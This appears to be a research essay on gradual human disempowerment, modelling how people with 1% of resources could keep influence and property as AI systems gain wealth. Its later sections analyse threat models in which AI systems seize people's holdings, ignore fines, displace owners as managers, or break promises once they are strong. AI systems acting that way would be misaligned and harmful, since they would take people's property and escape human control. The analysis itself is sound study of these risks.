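Three equal blocs never need people's help, because two of them always agree and together have 66%. With 99 blocs, people have as much power as any other bloc, but no single bloc decides the outcome very often.

Real blocs don't vote at random, and what they agree about may matter more than how often they agree. If two large blocs agree on 90% of proposals, people decide the other 10%. But those might all be disputes between AI companies about patents or contracts, while the companies agree to oppose higher taxes on AI profits. People would then have considerable power over questions they cared little about and none over the tax.

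In a ratio contest, splitting a large rival into smaller ones can raise or lower people's chance of winning, depending on r. Suppose people have ten units and a single rival has 990. If r is 2, people have a 0.01% chance of winning, which rises to 1% if the rival splits into 99 competitors with ten units each. If r is 0.5, the same split lowers people's chance from 9% to 1%. A lower r makes the contest noisier, which helps small competitors, but after the split people are no longer the only small competitor. They could still benefit from the split if some of the 99 wanted the same things they did.

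A small human share gives people more influence when AI systems and their owners disagree with one another about things people care about, and one side needs people's help to win.

### Can a side with 1% of the content win an argument?

With a small share of resources, people might still persuade voters or even powerful rivals. A commenter on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* imagines that groups who want people to stay in charge fund 1% of the AI systems that produce content, and groups who want AI in charge fund the other 99%. The commenter thinks the human side could still win, because a small fraction of the resources may be enough to make content about as engaging as it can get. If both sides' content is equally engaging, people can choose the message they prefer.

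The commenter compares this with the court of Louis XVI, which read Voltaire although he criticised the aristocracy. The court might have preferred an equally witty writer who flattered aristocrats, but witty writers were rare and none on its side could match him. If AI makes witty writing cheap, a small budget could buy as much of it as an audience can enjoy.

This argument requires r to be close to zero once a side has the resources to produce good content, and it requires the human side's message to be more appealing. If the human message is twice as effective, the human side wins 67% of the time when r is 0, 44% when r is 0.2, and 2% when r is 1.

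A co-author of the gradual disempowerment paper objects that culture also shapes what people find appealing. On this view, a side that makes nearly all the content can gradually change people's tastes, so the human message might lose its advantage. His example is anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan. He says their owners can influence what Elon Musk thinks, even though they have almost no money and Musk is more than ten million times richer.

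This example is evidence that wealth doesn't protect people from persuasion, but it also supports the commenter's claim that a side with very few resources can persuade people. The original poster replies that people will own the AI systems that make culture and can therefore control what those systems produce. Another critic answers that companies may compete to make whatever gets the most clicks, even if it is bad for the audience.

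*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence, from four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours, and could win up to £1,000. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something unrelated. The AI systems shifted them 4.6 points more.

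The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can provide. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly a debater's length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached using the AI that beat them. Removing those limits improved the AI's performance by 4.2 points.

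This comparison gives a very rough estimate of r. The unlimited AI wrote nearly six times as many words per message as the limited AI and shifted opinions by about 14 points instead of about 10. That is about 40% more persuasion, which corresponds to an r of about 0.2. If the same pattern held for much larger differences, a side with 1% of the output would win a little over a quarter of the time.

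That estimate could easily be wrong. Each person in the experiment talked to only one persuader, so the two sides never tried to persuade the same person. The AI's speed may have mattered as well as the number of words. And more money might buy a better AI system, not just more text from the same one. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that success in persuasion could come to depend on access to the most powerful systems, so that a campaign with a weaker case might beat one with more talented advocates.

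Other research is mixed on how much a better system helps. A study cited in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) found diminishing returns to model size when an AI writes a single political message. But *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) suggests that scale may help more in conversations than in fixed messages. A weaker system can also help defend people against a stronger one. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) found that private warnings from a weaker AI more than halved a stronger AI's success at steering people's decisions.

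The evidence therefore gives some support to the claim that a side with far fewer resources can still persuade people if its AI systems are about as good as the other side's. It gives much less support to the claim that people could compete without AI. Across the first two experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated how persuasive 275 people were, and none was more persuasive than the AI was on average.

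Outside an experiment, the human side would also have to get people's attention. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* calls this a critical bottleneck, because long conversations full of information change the most minds, but it is unclear how many people would choose to have them. If a social media feed picked posts at random, a side that made 1% of the posts would get 1% of the views, however good its posts were. It could get many more views if people searched for its posts or if the feed favoured posts that readers liked, but fewer if a company that wants AI in charge owned the feed.

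## What has happened where everyone got AI tools at once?

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, almost anyone with an internet connection has been able to use a capable AI system for little or no money. Freelancers, scientists and people with legal disputes got much the same tools as their rivals at about the same time, so we can check which gains lasted when their rivals gained too. A better cover letter helps an applicant only if it beats the other letters, but a working website is useful to its owner even if many other people have one.

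### Cover letters on a freelance platform

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and workers around the world compete for them. Each applicant names a price and writes a short cover letter. The study covers about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and 2.7 million applications from 212,000 workers. In April 2023, the site gave some paying members a button that writes the letter for them.

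The study tests a theory that the economist Michael Spence published in 1973. Employers can't see how good an applicant is, but they can see whether a letter responds to the details of the job. If good applicants find such letters easier to write, they will write more of them, and employers can treat a tailored letter as a sign of ability. This works even if the letter has no other use, as long as writing it takes effort.

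Galdin and Silbert had an AI model grade the letters on nine questions, such as whether the writer understood the task, and combined the grades into a score from 0 to 18. Questions about tailoring counted double, and workers who pasted in an old letter got no points on those questions. They measured effort by the time between a worker's first click on the job and the application. Before ChatGPT, that time averaged a minute and a half.

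Even so, before ChatGPT, the theory described the market well. Workers who spent longer on their letters tailored them more, and if they got the job, they were more likely to finish it with a five-star rating. Employers were willing to pay more for workers who sent tailored letters, but not measurably more for those who wrote in good English or a professional tone.

| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
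|---|---|---|
| Average letter score | 5.2 | 7.5 (11.9 with the site's AI tool) |
| Price cut that helps as much as a better letter | $26 | $15 |
| Increase in the chance of getting the job from three extra points | 30–40% | About 10% |
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Chance that an application succeeds, relative to before | 1 | 0.45 |
| Chance that an employer hires anyone, relative to before | 1 | 0.97 |

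A "better letter" here is one standard deviation better, and the later letter scores and price cut come from jobs posted after March 2024.

Cover letters improved a lot, and employers gave them much less weight. The letters' scores varied more than before, so similarity between letters doesn't explain the change. But a high score no longer meant that the worker had made an effort. Among letters from the site's AI tool, the ones that took workers longest scored lower on average. A good letter also stopped predicting whether the worker would do the job well. Time spent on the application still predicted this, but employers couldn't see it.

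Employers in the sample posted nearly as many jobs a month as before and filled almost the same fraction of them. Because applications had doubled, each had half the chance of leading to a hire. AI may not explain all the extra applications. Only 14% of them used the site's own tool, and Galdin and Silbert couldn't tell who used ChatGPT or something similar. First-time workers also sent a larger share of the applications than before.

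The average time spent on an application fell from 1.47 minutes to 1.08, but each application was less than half as likely to succeed, so workers spent about 60% more time for every job they won. Fred Hirsch described the same sort of waste among job candidates who all study longer for the same few posts.

The tool could still help a worker who had it when others didn't. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) used data from the same website to compare how outcomes changed for workers after they got access to the tool with how they changed for others over the same period. Access raised a worker's chance of hearing back from an employer, and the letters of weaker writers improved most. Employers gave less weight to letters and more to workers' past jobs on the site. The paper found no evidence that overall hiring or wages changed over the six months it covers.

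When employers rely on past jobs to judge applicants, able newcomers suffer because they have none to show. To estimate how much this matters, Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which cover letters reveal nothing. The ablest fifth of workers got jobs 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Wages fell by 5%, and the total benefit to workers and employers fell by 1%. These results come from a model of the market before ChatGPT, not from observed changes, and real employers in 2024 still gave letters some weight. But the simulation shows that when everyone's gains cancel out, some people can end up worse off than before. Here, able workers lose out because they can no longer prove their ability with two minutes' work on a letter.

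The loss may not be as large elsewhere. *Labor market signals* (2026) also found that AI improved letters, especially those of weaker applicants. But the improvements were mostly in standard passages that recruiters care little about, and they brought no extra interviews. The economist Bo Cowgill argues in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a podcast episode from Empiricrafting, that under some conditions AI can also make differences in skill easier to see. This could happen if skilled people get more out of AI, so that their applications pull further ahead.

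### Twice as many papers

Science is a less clear-cut case. Everyone can use a new result in a paper, no matter who else is publishing, but the paper's author is also competing with other authors for readers, jobs and reputation.

Many researchers post their papers on arXiv, the world's largest preprint server, before a journal has reviewed them. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that the site received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Monthly submissions roughly doubled over the first eight years, then roughly doubled again in the next two. Boboris attributes part of the recent increase to AI tools, which make some parts of research faster. The September 2026 submissions also produced almost 9,000 support tickets for arXiv's staff and volunteer moderators.

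On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month. Boboris explains that AI has put in doubt the practical limit on how fast people can write papers. The cap is a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that submissions rose anyway, to a record 42,152 in October. That isn't surprising, since about 21,000 people could have sent that many papers without breaking the rule. October is also one day longer than September, and submissions per day rose by only about 1%. The average increase over the previous two years was nearly 3% a month. The cap may have slowed growth a little, but one month is too short to tell.

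We can't tell from these figures how many of the new papers are good. If half of them contain real discoveries, people have gained a great deal of knowledge. Competition for readers is easier to predict. If the number of papers doubles and scientists read only as many as before, the average paper loses half its readers. A researcher who also doubles her output keeps her readers, while one who writes as much as before loses half of hers. So each researcher has a reason to write more, even if all of them would prefer to write less.

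Avasthi (2026) objects that, under the cap, the amount of science entering the record depends on how much time moderators have rather than how much science people do. On this view, work done with AI is still human science, because people choose the questions and judge the results. If the cap keeps out good papers, it gives up a gain that everyone could share in order to limit a competition in which people's gains cancel out.

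Under the cap, a researcher with a thousand AI agents may submit up to two papers a month, the same as a researcher with none. Because the limit is per person, like votes in an election, greater resources don't automatically lead to a greater share of submissions. A rich laboratory could still get around the limit by having more of its staff submit papers.

### Lawsuits without lawyers

People in the United States may sue in federal court without a lawyer, but few used to try, because a complaint has to meet demanding legal standards. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) examined more than 4.5 million civil cases, excluding prisoners' suits. The share of cases involving people who represented themselves was 11% for about two decades and reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. The number of self-represented lawsuits averaged about 23,000 a year from 2005 to 2022 and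 rose to 41,490 in 2025, according to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026).

The increase was concentrated in cases where a plaintiff mainly needs to tell a well-organised story, such as civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure disputes. There was essentially no increase in patent or securities cases, which take sustained expertise. Shah and Levy also ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 complaints, including many written by lawyers. The detector flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022 and 18% of those from early 2026.

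None of this proves that AI caused the increase. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* points out that filings began to rise in 2021, before ChatGPT, as household debt grew. In 2025 the Trump administration also cut back the federal agencies that used to bring cases for people who can't afford lawyers. The response adds that detectors can be unreliable and that the benchmark for the one used here didn't include legal documents.

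*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) addresses one of these objections, that the increase continues an old trend. Across 2.8 million filings, the share of plaintiffs without lawyers rose by less than 0.1 percentage points a year before ChatGPT and by about 3 points a year afterwards. An old trend doesn't easily explain that jump, but the political changes of 2025 could have contributed to it. AI probably contributed too, though nobody has shown how much.

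It is less clear that AI helps plaintiffs win. Cohen-Sasson identified complaints with signs of AI writing, such as even sentence lengths and words that AI systems overuse. Among complaints that didn't use a standard form, the flagged ones had a median of 6.0 legal citations per thousand words, compared with 4.4 for the others. But among cases that had ended, courts dismissed 61.1% of the flagged ones and 53.6% of the others, and plaintiffs in flagged cases were no more likely to win. People who used AI may have had weaker cases, so we can't conclude that AI made any particular complaint worse. About 79% of plaintiffs with flagged complaints were suing for the first time in the sample, compared with 70% of the others.

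Cohen-Sasson therefore distinguishes the ability to draft a complaint from the ability to get a remedy. But even if the chance of success stays the same, more lawsuits should produce more successes. This seems to have happened with settlements. Shah and Levy found that the mix of outcomes hardly changed while the number of cases grew. Before ChatGPT, about 390 cases a quarter settled within 180 days of filing, and by the second quarter of 2025 more than 900 did.

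That is a gain for the people who settled if the terms were worth having, but the records don't show whether they were. Outright wins stayed below 1% of the cases that ended within 180 days. In an interview for MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Levy says he thinks it is unclear whether people now have better access to justice in any substantive sense.

Freelancers' gains cancelled out because there were no more jobs than before. One plaintiff's settlement doesn't leave fewer for others. But plaintiffs compete with defendants, and defendants and their lawyers can use AI too. The number of entries on the court's record in a case's first 180 days rose by 38% in cases where people represented themselves and by 23% in cases with lawyers. If each side answers the other's extra documents with more of its own, neither may gain much.

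Plaintiffs also share a limited number of judges, and only Congress can create more permanent federal judgeships. Cases don't take longer than they used to, so plaintiffs aren't yet visibly competing for judges' time. If queues form, plaintiffs will lose some of the benefit of complaints being easier to write, as job applicants did with cover letters.

### Gains that don't depend on being ahead

AI also helps people do work whose value doesn't depend on what their rivals can do. Shah and Levy list randomised and similar studies that found productivity gains in writing, customer service, consulting, job search, programming and entrepreneurship. Less able workers often gained most, though not in the studies of programming and entrepreneurship. The software proofs from Anthropic and Theorem are a clear case of people doing something new, and a program that can't crash on a given input is just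 as safe when every other program is safe too.

The same tool can produce both kinds of gain. Suppose 100 customer-service workers each solve ten problems a day, and AI raises this to twelve. Customers get 200 more problems solved a day, and they keep this benefit even when every worker has the tool. But suppose the company also promotes only its best worker each year. A worker who starts using AI before her colleagues may have a better chance of promotion, but she loses that advantage once they use it too.

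Experiments can make these two kinds of gain hard to tell apart because they usually compare people who are given AI with people who don't have it. If a job-search tool raises its users' chance of being hired from 10% to 15%, more people may have found work, or the users may have taken jobs from everyone else. To find out which, researchers have to count everyone who was hired, including people without the tool. The two studies of Freelancer.com reached such different conclusions partly because Cui and colleagues mainly compared workers with one another, while Galdin and Silbert looked at the whole market.

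Results about customer service or programming are more likely to hold when everyone has AI, because the experimenters count solved problems or finished code. But we can't tell from them who will get the money. A programmer who finishes twice as much work may earn more, or her employer may instead keep the extra income or hire half as many programmers.

### A share of activity is not a share of influence

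National statistics show broadly who is getting the money. Roytburg (2026), in *'I don't think there's a floor'*, reports that the US labour share fell to 52.8% in mid-2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, while profit margins reached a record 14.9% of GDP. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, thinks the productivity gains behind these shifts largely predate the AI boom. Roytburg traces the gains to a decade of ordinary automation, cost-cutting and investment.

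Daco doesn't expect the decline to stop at 50% if the gains keep going to a small number of firms. But the record low doesn't measure AI's effect so far, and we can't infer from it whether the labour share will eventually approach zero, as some growth models predict. It is also a poor example of workers getting richer while their share shrinks, because pay rose by 2.6% but, by Daco's estimate, was flat or slightly down after inflation.

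AI's share of an activity doesn't measure its influence over that activity, though people sometimes use such shares to track AI's growing role. The 18% of complaints that contained AI text in early 2026 doesn't show that AI systems had 18% of the influence over who sues whom, since word processors are used to produce nearly all complaints and have no influence over that.

An AI system's influence depends on how much it changes what happens. If a tenant has already decided to sue her landlord and asks an AI system to write the complaint, the AI writes all the text but changes little. If she asks whether to sue and the AI talks her out of it, it may have prevented a lawsuit, but there is no complaint for an AI-text detector to check.

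A large share of the activity can also have little influence. American agencies invite the public to comment before they change a regulation. Marcum and Paine, who both used to read such comments in federal jobs, note in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026) that the law doesn't require agencies to consider how many they receive. The substance of each distinct argument matters more under the law. If AI wrote 99,000 of 100,000 comments and all of its comments made the same point, it would account for 99% of the comments but only one argument. Marcum and Paine acknowledge that a high count still attracts attention and gives a rough idea of public opinion.

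Conversely, an AI system that selects what people see could have much more influence than one that writes most of it. Freelancer.com uses an algorithm to rank the applications for each job, mostly by the worker's reputation and past performance. The algorithm writes none of the letters, so a measure of who produces the text would leave it out. But employers considered only about 12 of the 29 applications for an average job before ChatGPT, and about 17 of 63 afterwards. As the number of letters grows, more depends on which ones appear at the top.

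### What these cases can't show about AI systems that hold wealth

In all of these cases, people used AI and received the benefits: the freelancers kept their fees, the plaintiffs kept their settlements, and the scientists put their names on the papers. The employers, defendants and readers they dealt with were also people or organisations run by people. We can't learn from these cases how an AI system with its own wealth would spend it, or whether it would hire anyone.

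The rivals also had similar tools. By October 2025, any Freelancer.com member who paid at least $10 a month could use the letter-writing button. When everyone in a contest improves by about the same amount, most people end up roughly where they started. In the 1% world, people's rivals gain far more than people do, so people may fall far behind in contests that depend on resources. The freelance market therefore probably makes such contests look less risky for people than they would be. It also doesn't show whether people would keep benefits that seem safe now, such as cheap software, if AI systems bid up the price of the energy needed to run it.

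The usual statistics might also fail to show that AI systems had become rich, because the labour share doesn't measure who controls property. If an AI system ran a company for its own ends, the profits would count as capital income, just as they would if pensioners owned the company. The labour share could therefore stay at 52.8% while most capital passed out of human control. To detect this, statisticians would have to record who can decide how each company spends its profits.

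## Can people keep their gains once others hold most of the power?

Someone who lives on investments doesn't need a job, but does need courts and police to stop others from taking those investments. In the 1% world, people own ten times what they owned before, while AI systems or their owners hold the other 99%. People stay rich only if the holders of the 99% don't take the rest.

### Living on property

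Matthew Barnett thinks wages will probably fall below subsistence within a century, but he doesn't think people would have to be poor. In an online discussion of the gradual disempowerment paper, he argues that people could own land, businesses and financial investments, and trade these with AI systems for whatever they need. Retirees already live comfortably without selling their labour, relying on savings, investments and government welfare.

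Barnett also denies that being much weaker than everyone else is dangerous in itself. The rest of humanity could already kill any one person or take her possessions with little effort, but most people don't live in fear of this because the law protects them. He thinks the law could protect people in the same way if AI systems became stronger than all of humanity.

One critic asked what people could offer AI systems that do everything better. Property is a reasonable answer for people who have some, but a quarter of Americans own nothing or owe more than they own.

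It is harder to explain who would enforce the law. Another critic asked whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their habitat. The comparison is a little unfair to Barnett, because people, unlike chimpanzees, will write the first laws that AI systems live under. But humanity's position among AI systems would differ from a person's position in today's society. Nearly everyone today is weak alone, so nearly everyone wants laws against theft, and workers who pay for pensions expect to grow old themselves. AI systems might want laws that protect their property from one another, but they will never become human, so they could write laws that leave people out. Barnett's argument works best if there are many AI systems and each is weak compared with the rest, because a system that helped to rob people might then worry that it would be next.

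Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose a way for the law to influence AI systems directly. Groups of AI agents would act through "algorithmic corporations", which people would own and AI systems would run. These corporations could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. A corporation's actions would count legally only if they carried its digital certificate, so courts would know whom to hold responsible. AI agents need money and computing power for almost any goal, which gives them a reason to avoid fines even if they don't care about the law. For example, if a corporation could gain 10 units by cheating but would pay a fine of 50 units if caught, cheating wouldn't be worthwhile when the chance of getting caught was above 20%.

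A fine works only if the court can collect it. Courts can probably collect when one corporation misbehaves and the others obey. If most AI systems refused to pay, and the police depended on AI systems too, the fines would be worthless. The proposal therefore seems better at protecting people from individual AI systems than from most of them at once.

Barnett's critics also asked whether AI systems would get higher returns than people and end up owning all the capital. This could happen, but it threatens people's share more than their standard of living. Suppose people own 99% of all wealth, earn 5% a year and spend three percentage points of that, while AI systems own the other 1%, earn 10% a year and spend nothing. After a century people own only about 5% of all wealth, but they are seven times as rich as when they started.

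### Can owners keep control of what they own?

Beren argues that even if people owned all the capital when advanced AI arrived, they would gradually lose their share without theft or violence. One reason is that it is hard to own part of everything. Index funds hold large, established companies, but most of the growth in an economic revolution goes to new ones. Some new companies also need little outside money, so their founders keep most of the shares.

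Another reason is that owners can't charge every customer the most that customer would pay. Suppose people own all the machines and rent them to three AI systems, which could earn 10, 7 and 4 units by using one. If the owners have to charge every system the same price, they make the most by charging 7. The first two systems each rent a machine, and the first keeps 3 units. To capture all the earnings, the owners would have to charge each system a different price, but each system knows much better than they do what it can earn. The first system can invest its 3 units and eventually buy its own machines, as long as the law lets it own what it earns.

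Even small losses add up over repeated rounds of growth. Beren imagines that the original owners lose 1% of the value to newcomers in each round, but he thinks that in practice owners usually keep less than half.

| What the original owners keep in each round | Rounds until they hold less than 1% of the total |
|---|---|
| 99% | 459 |
| 90% | 44 |
| 50% | 7 |

Fast growth makes the rounds shorter, so people lose their share sooner, but it can also make them richer. If the economy doubles in each round, owners who keep 90% of their share end the round with 1.8 times as much as before. Those who keep 50% stay as rich as they were, and those who keep less get poorer.

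People could also lose control of companies while still owning them. Beren points out that managers know far more about a company than its shareholders do, and care more about it than someone who owns a tiny part of thousands of companies. He thinks that if AI systems became the managers, people might pass the point of no return while still legally owning nearly everything.

Beren thinks people would probably live much better than now during a transition lasting decades or centuries, and that their political power on Earth would outlast their economic power. He proposes preventing AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves without people. He thinks companies have little reason to build such systems, because obedient ones are more useful. One commenter on his essay replied that agents, like employees, are more valuable when they can pursue a goal for a long time,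 so companies will build long-term agents quickly.

Another commenter thinks people would keep most of the capital if their AI systems were reliably loyal. People who owned 90% of the capital could have about 90% of the AI managers, inventors and investors working for them. These owners would know as much as any independent AI system, and their managers wouldn't cheat them. This seems right, but it assumes that nobody uses force and that engineers have learned how to make very capable AI systems do what their owners want.

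### A small share is cheap to respect and cheap to seize

If the holders of the other 99% took everything people had, they would become only about 1% richer. In the thirty-year version of the 1% world, the total grows by about 26% a year, so growth alone would make them that much richer in 16 days.

Even slight generosity from the wealthy could also make other people much richer. Rudolf Laine, who forecasts that capital will matter more than ever after AGI, considers a case in which American billionaires give 1% of their wealth to people in other countries. He calculates that the billionaires' wealth would have to double 16 times for that 1% to come to $500,000 for every person on Earth. If it doubled every six months, that would take eight years.

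Whether a slight concern for people is enough to protect their holdings depends on how much the stronger side still wants more as it grows richer. Suppose it gives 1% of the weight in its decisions to people's holdings and 99% to its own. If it values holdings logarithmically, so that each doubling matters as much as the last, it will leave people 1% of everything. If each extra unit matters as much as the last, it will take everything.

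A side with no concern for people will compare what it could take from them with what it could lose. The result depends on how strongly wealth affects fighting. In the ratio formula for contests, each side's chance of winning is proportional to its wealth raised to the power r. Suppose people have ten units of wealth, their rival has 990, and the winner takes everything. If r is 1, the rival has a 99% chance of gaining ten units and a 1% chance of losing 990, so on average it gains nothing, and any damage from the fight would leave it worse off. If r is 2, its chance of losing is only about 0.01%, and it can expect to gain about 9.9 units, minus the damage. People are then safe only if they can do damage worth about as much as everything they own.

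Others could seize people's property without fighting. Whoever controls the government could raise taxes on land, change the rules of inheritance, or let people's shares lose their voting rights. Each change might seem too small to be worth resisting.

### Why promises may not hold

AI systems or their owners might promise to leave people a fair share, but people would have to trust a party that will later be strong enough to break its promise. This is a commitment problem, which the political scientist James Fearon used in 1995 to explain why states sometimes fight wars that leave both sides worse off than a deal would.

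Suppose people and AI systems will share 100 units of output a year for ten years. If people tried to take control of everything in the first year, they would have a 60% chance of succeeding, but the struggle would permanently destroy a fifth of all output. They could expect 60% of 80 units, or 48 a year, for a total of 480. From the second year on, their chance of winning would be only 5%, so they could expect 4 units a year from fighting.

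A lasting even split would be better for both sides than fighting. People would get 500 units instead of 480, and AI systems would get 500 instead of 320. But from the second year on, AI systems could cut people's part to 4 units a year, and people would have nothing to gain by fighting back. The most people can count on from a peaceful deal is all 100 units in the first year and 4 in each of the other nine, or 136 in total. That is much less than the 480 they would get by fighting, so people fight at once.

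Robert Powell later showed that this happens when a sudden shift in power is large compared with what a fight would destroy. Suppose instead that people's chance of winning falls by five percentage points a year, from 60% in the first year to 15% in the tenth. AI systems can then keep the peace by giving people 84 units in the first year and 8 fewer each year after that, down to 12 in the tenth. People get 480 units in total, and accepting is a sensible decision every year because they never have a reason to fight. Gradual change therefore makes conflict less likely, but people still end up with only 12% of output.

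Growth can also make a small share acceptable, because it may be worth more than a larger share of a smaller economy. Suppose that fighting in the first year would end advanced AI, so people would get only the old economy if they won. If they kept the peace, AI would raise output 11-fold from the second year on. The 4% that people could still secure would then be 44 units a year, and they could get up to 496 units in total, compared with the 480 they could expect from fighting. But AI systems give them that 4% only because people could still do some harm. If people had no chance of winning, they could count on nothing, however fast the economy grew.

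The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson applied the same reasoning to democracy. When ordinary people threaten to revolt, a ruling elite can promise to share its wealth, but the people know it may break this promise once the crowds go home. Giving them the vote makes the promise more believable, because taking back the vote is harder than stopping a payment. In Trammell and Patel's summary of the argument, democracy spread because industrialisation gave economic power to a large mass of workers who could easily organise. This suggests, worryingly, that if workers lose their economic power to AI, they may then lose their political power too.

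Trammell and Patel don't think people have to lose their gains. People can have power because others need their work or because they could destroy things. AI might give more people the ability to destroy even as it makes workers unnecessary. They compare power to physical fitness, which people used to get from work and now have to get at the gym. Perhaps a society could deliberately give its citizens enough power to demand a say in how laws are written, but not enough to devastate the world. Nobody has worked out how to do this, and a weapon that lets a majority resist a tyrant may also let a few people harm everyone else.

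AI might also make promises easier to believe. Trammell and Patel note that people may find it much easier to bind AI systems to a policy than to bind other people. If anyone could check that an AI system would always respect property, and that nobody could retrain it, people could safely accept the even split. They would still have to trust the owners of AI systems to keep any promises the owners made themselves.

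### When states and firms no longer need people

Laine argues that institutions treat people well now mainly because, for the past two centuries, a country that wanted to be strong has needed educated workers, a prosperous middle class to buy things, and enough freedom for science and business. People could also threaten to strike, or tell the government that investing in them would make the country stronger in ten years. Once AI can do all the work that keeps the economy and the army going, these threats and promises no longer give people leverage. Feudal rulers had a reason to take as much as they could from peasants, whereas Laine thinks people in an AI economy would be more irrelevant than exploited.

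Firms would need people less for a similar reason. The space company Blue Origin started two years before SpaceX and had more money for most of its history, but SpaceX has been far more successful, which Laine attributes to its exceptional talent and intense culture. Talent is hard to buy because the best people are rare, hard to recognise and often unwilling to work for whoever pays most. But if an AI is a brilliant researcher, a company can run as many copies of it as it can pay for.

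Laine also says states became kinder because moral ideas changed and richer countries could afford to help the poor. AI would make help even more affordable, and it needn't reverse the change in moral ideas. States already spend a great deal on people who will never work again, though pensioners vote and have children who work. In a later review of his essay, Laine says one of the main open questions is how far competition between states explains why modern institutions treat people well. He suggests locking in the state's benevolence while people still have leverage.

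Countries that depend on oil revenue offer a partial test. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, argue that such states have little incentive to look after their people because they don't depend on taxing them. They cite Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples and write that most citizens there live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where citizens are well off by world standards and get free schooling and health care. But Saudi citizens have very little say in who governs them, so they are a better example of relative than absolute disempowerment.

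Norway is also rich in oil, and its citizens are both wealthy and powerful. It was already a democracy when it found the oil, which suggests that people who have political power before the money arrives can keep it. But Norway still needs its citizens to work, so we can't tell from its example what would happen in a democracy that didn't need its citizens' labor.

Irwin and colleagues use a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood to show how little a government could raise from wages:

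highest possible labour-tax revenue, as a share of output = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the capital share, and ε measures how much taxable wages shrink when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5, a government can raise at most 46% of output when wages are 60% of income, but only 5% when wages are 5%. To keep spending as it does now, the government would then have to tax something other than wages.

### Taxing AI income while people still have the vote

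Votes don't depend on wealth. If people in the 1% world still controlled the government, they could tax the holders of the other 99% of wealth and live on the proceeds. If income were divided in the same way as wealth, a 1% tax on everyone else's income would almost double people's income, and a 10% tax would make it about eleven times as large.

Trammell and Patel think redistribution should become easier as long as democracy lasts. Governments now let people keep much of what they earn so that they will work hard and start companies, but this would no longer be necessary if AI did the work. People also tend to see income from capital, especially inherited capital, as less deserved than wages.

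The main practical obstacle is that owners can move their capital to countries with lower taxes. A factory can't easily move, but its owner can build the next one somewhere else. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If capital earns 5% a year and all new investment goes to the other country, that country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first in about a decade. If capital earns 100% a year, this takes at most one year. Robot factories also wouldn't need skilled workers nearby, so they could be built almost anywhere, including in international waters and space.

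Countries face the same kind of commitment problem as people and AI systems. They could agree on a common tax, but a country that refused might attract so much capital that it soon outgrew all the others combined, leaving them unable to punish it.

Irwin and colleagues propose taxing AI where customers use it instead of where the data centres are. Their "token tax" is a percentage added to the price of tokens, the small pieces of text by which companies bill for AI models. The companies that rent out computers would check the token count. A company couldn't avoid the tax by moving its data centre, and countries without data centres could collect it too.

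The tax applies only to final consumers, and Irwin and colleagues intend it for an economy in which people are still the main consumers. In the 1% world, AI systems or their owners do most of the spending. If the tax covered only what ordinary people bought, it would collect money from them and hand it back. To transfer wealth from AI systems to people, it would have to cover what AI systems use for their own purposes. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass the law while they still have an incentive to, but a future government could repeal it.

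### Protecting a level or protecting a share

Some policies guarantee people a certain standard of living, while others preserve their share of output. Suppose a basic income costs 10% of output, and output then grows 1,000-fold. If the income always buys the same goods, it ends up costing 0.01% of output. If the government keeps it at 10% of output, each payment becomes 1,000 times as large. In a depression, though, people would be safer with the fixed amount.

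| Policy | What it protects | How people could lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Basic income with fixed purchasing power | A standard of living | The government stops paying |
| Basic income set at a percentage of output | A share of income | The government stops paying |
| Tax on capital, paid to people as capital | A share of ownership | Owners move their capital abroad, or people sell what they receive |
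| Public fund that owns part of every company | A share of ownership | The fund spends more than other owners do, or its managers stop obeying the public |

Neither kind of basic income gives people any control over companies. Trammell and Patel argue that only redistributing capital itself would keep economic power widely spread. They favour a progressive tax on capital, high taxes on large inheritances and subsidies for small ones. They also suggest requiring every owner to spend a minimum amount each year, which would stop those who save everything from accumulating wealth faster than the rest. This rule would affect AI systems too, whereas inheritance taxes wouldn't, because AI systems needn't die.

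A public fund wouldn't necessarily keep its share either. Suppose it owns 10% of all wealth, every investment returns 10% a year, and the fund pays out three percentage points of that while other owners reinvest everything. After a century the fund is about 870 times as large, which protects people's standard of living very well, but its share of all wealth has fallen to 0.7%.

A surprisingly small tax could protect the share. If people's wealth grows three percentage points a year more slowly than AI systems' wealth, the annual tax on AI systems' wealth that keeps the human share constant is

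tax rate = 3% × human share

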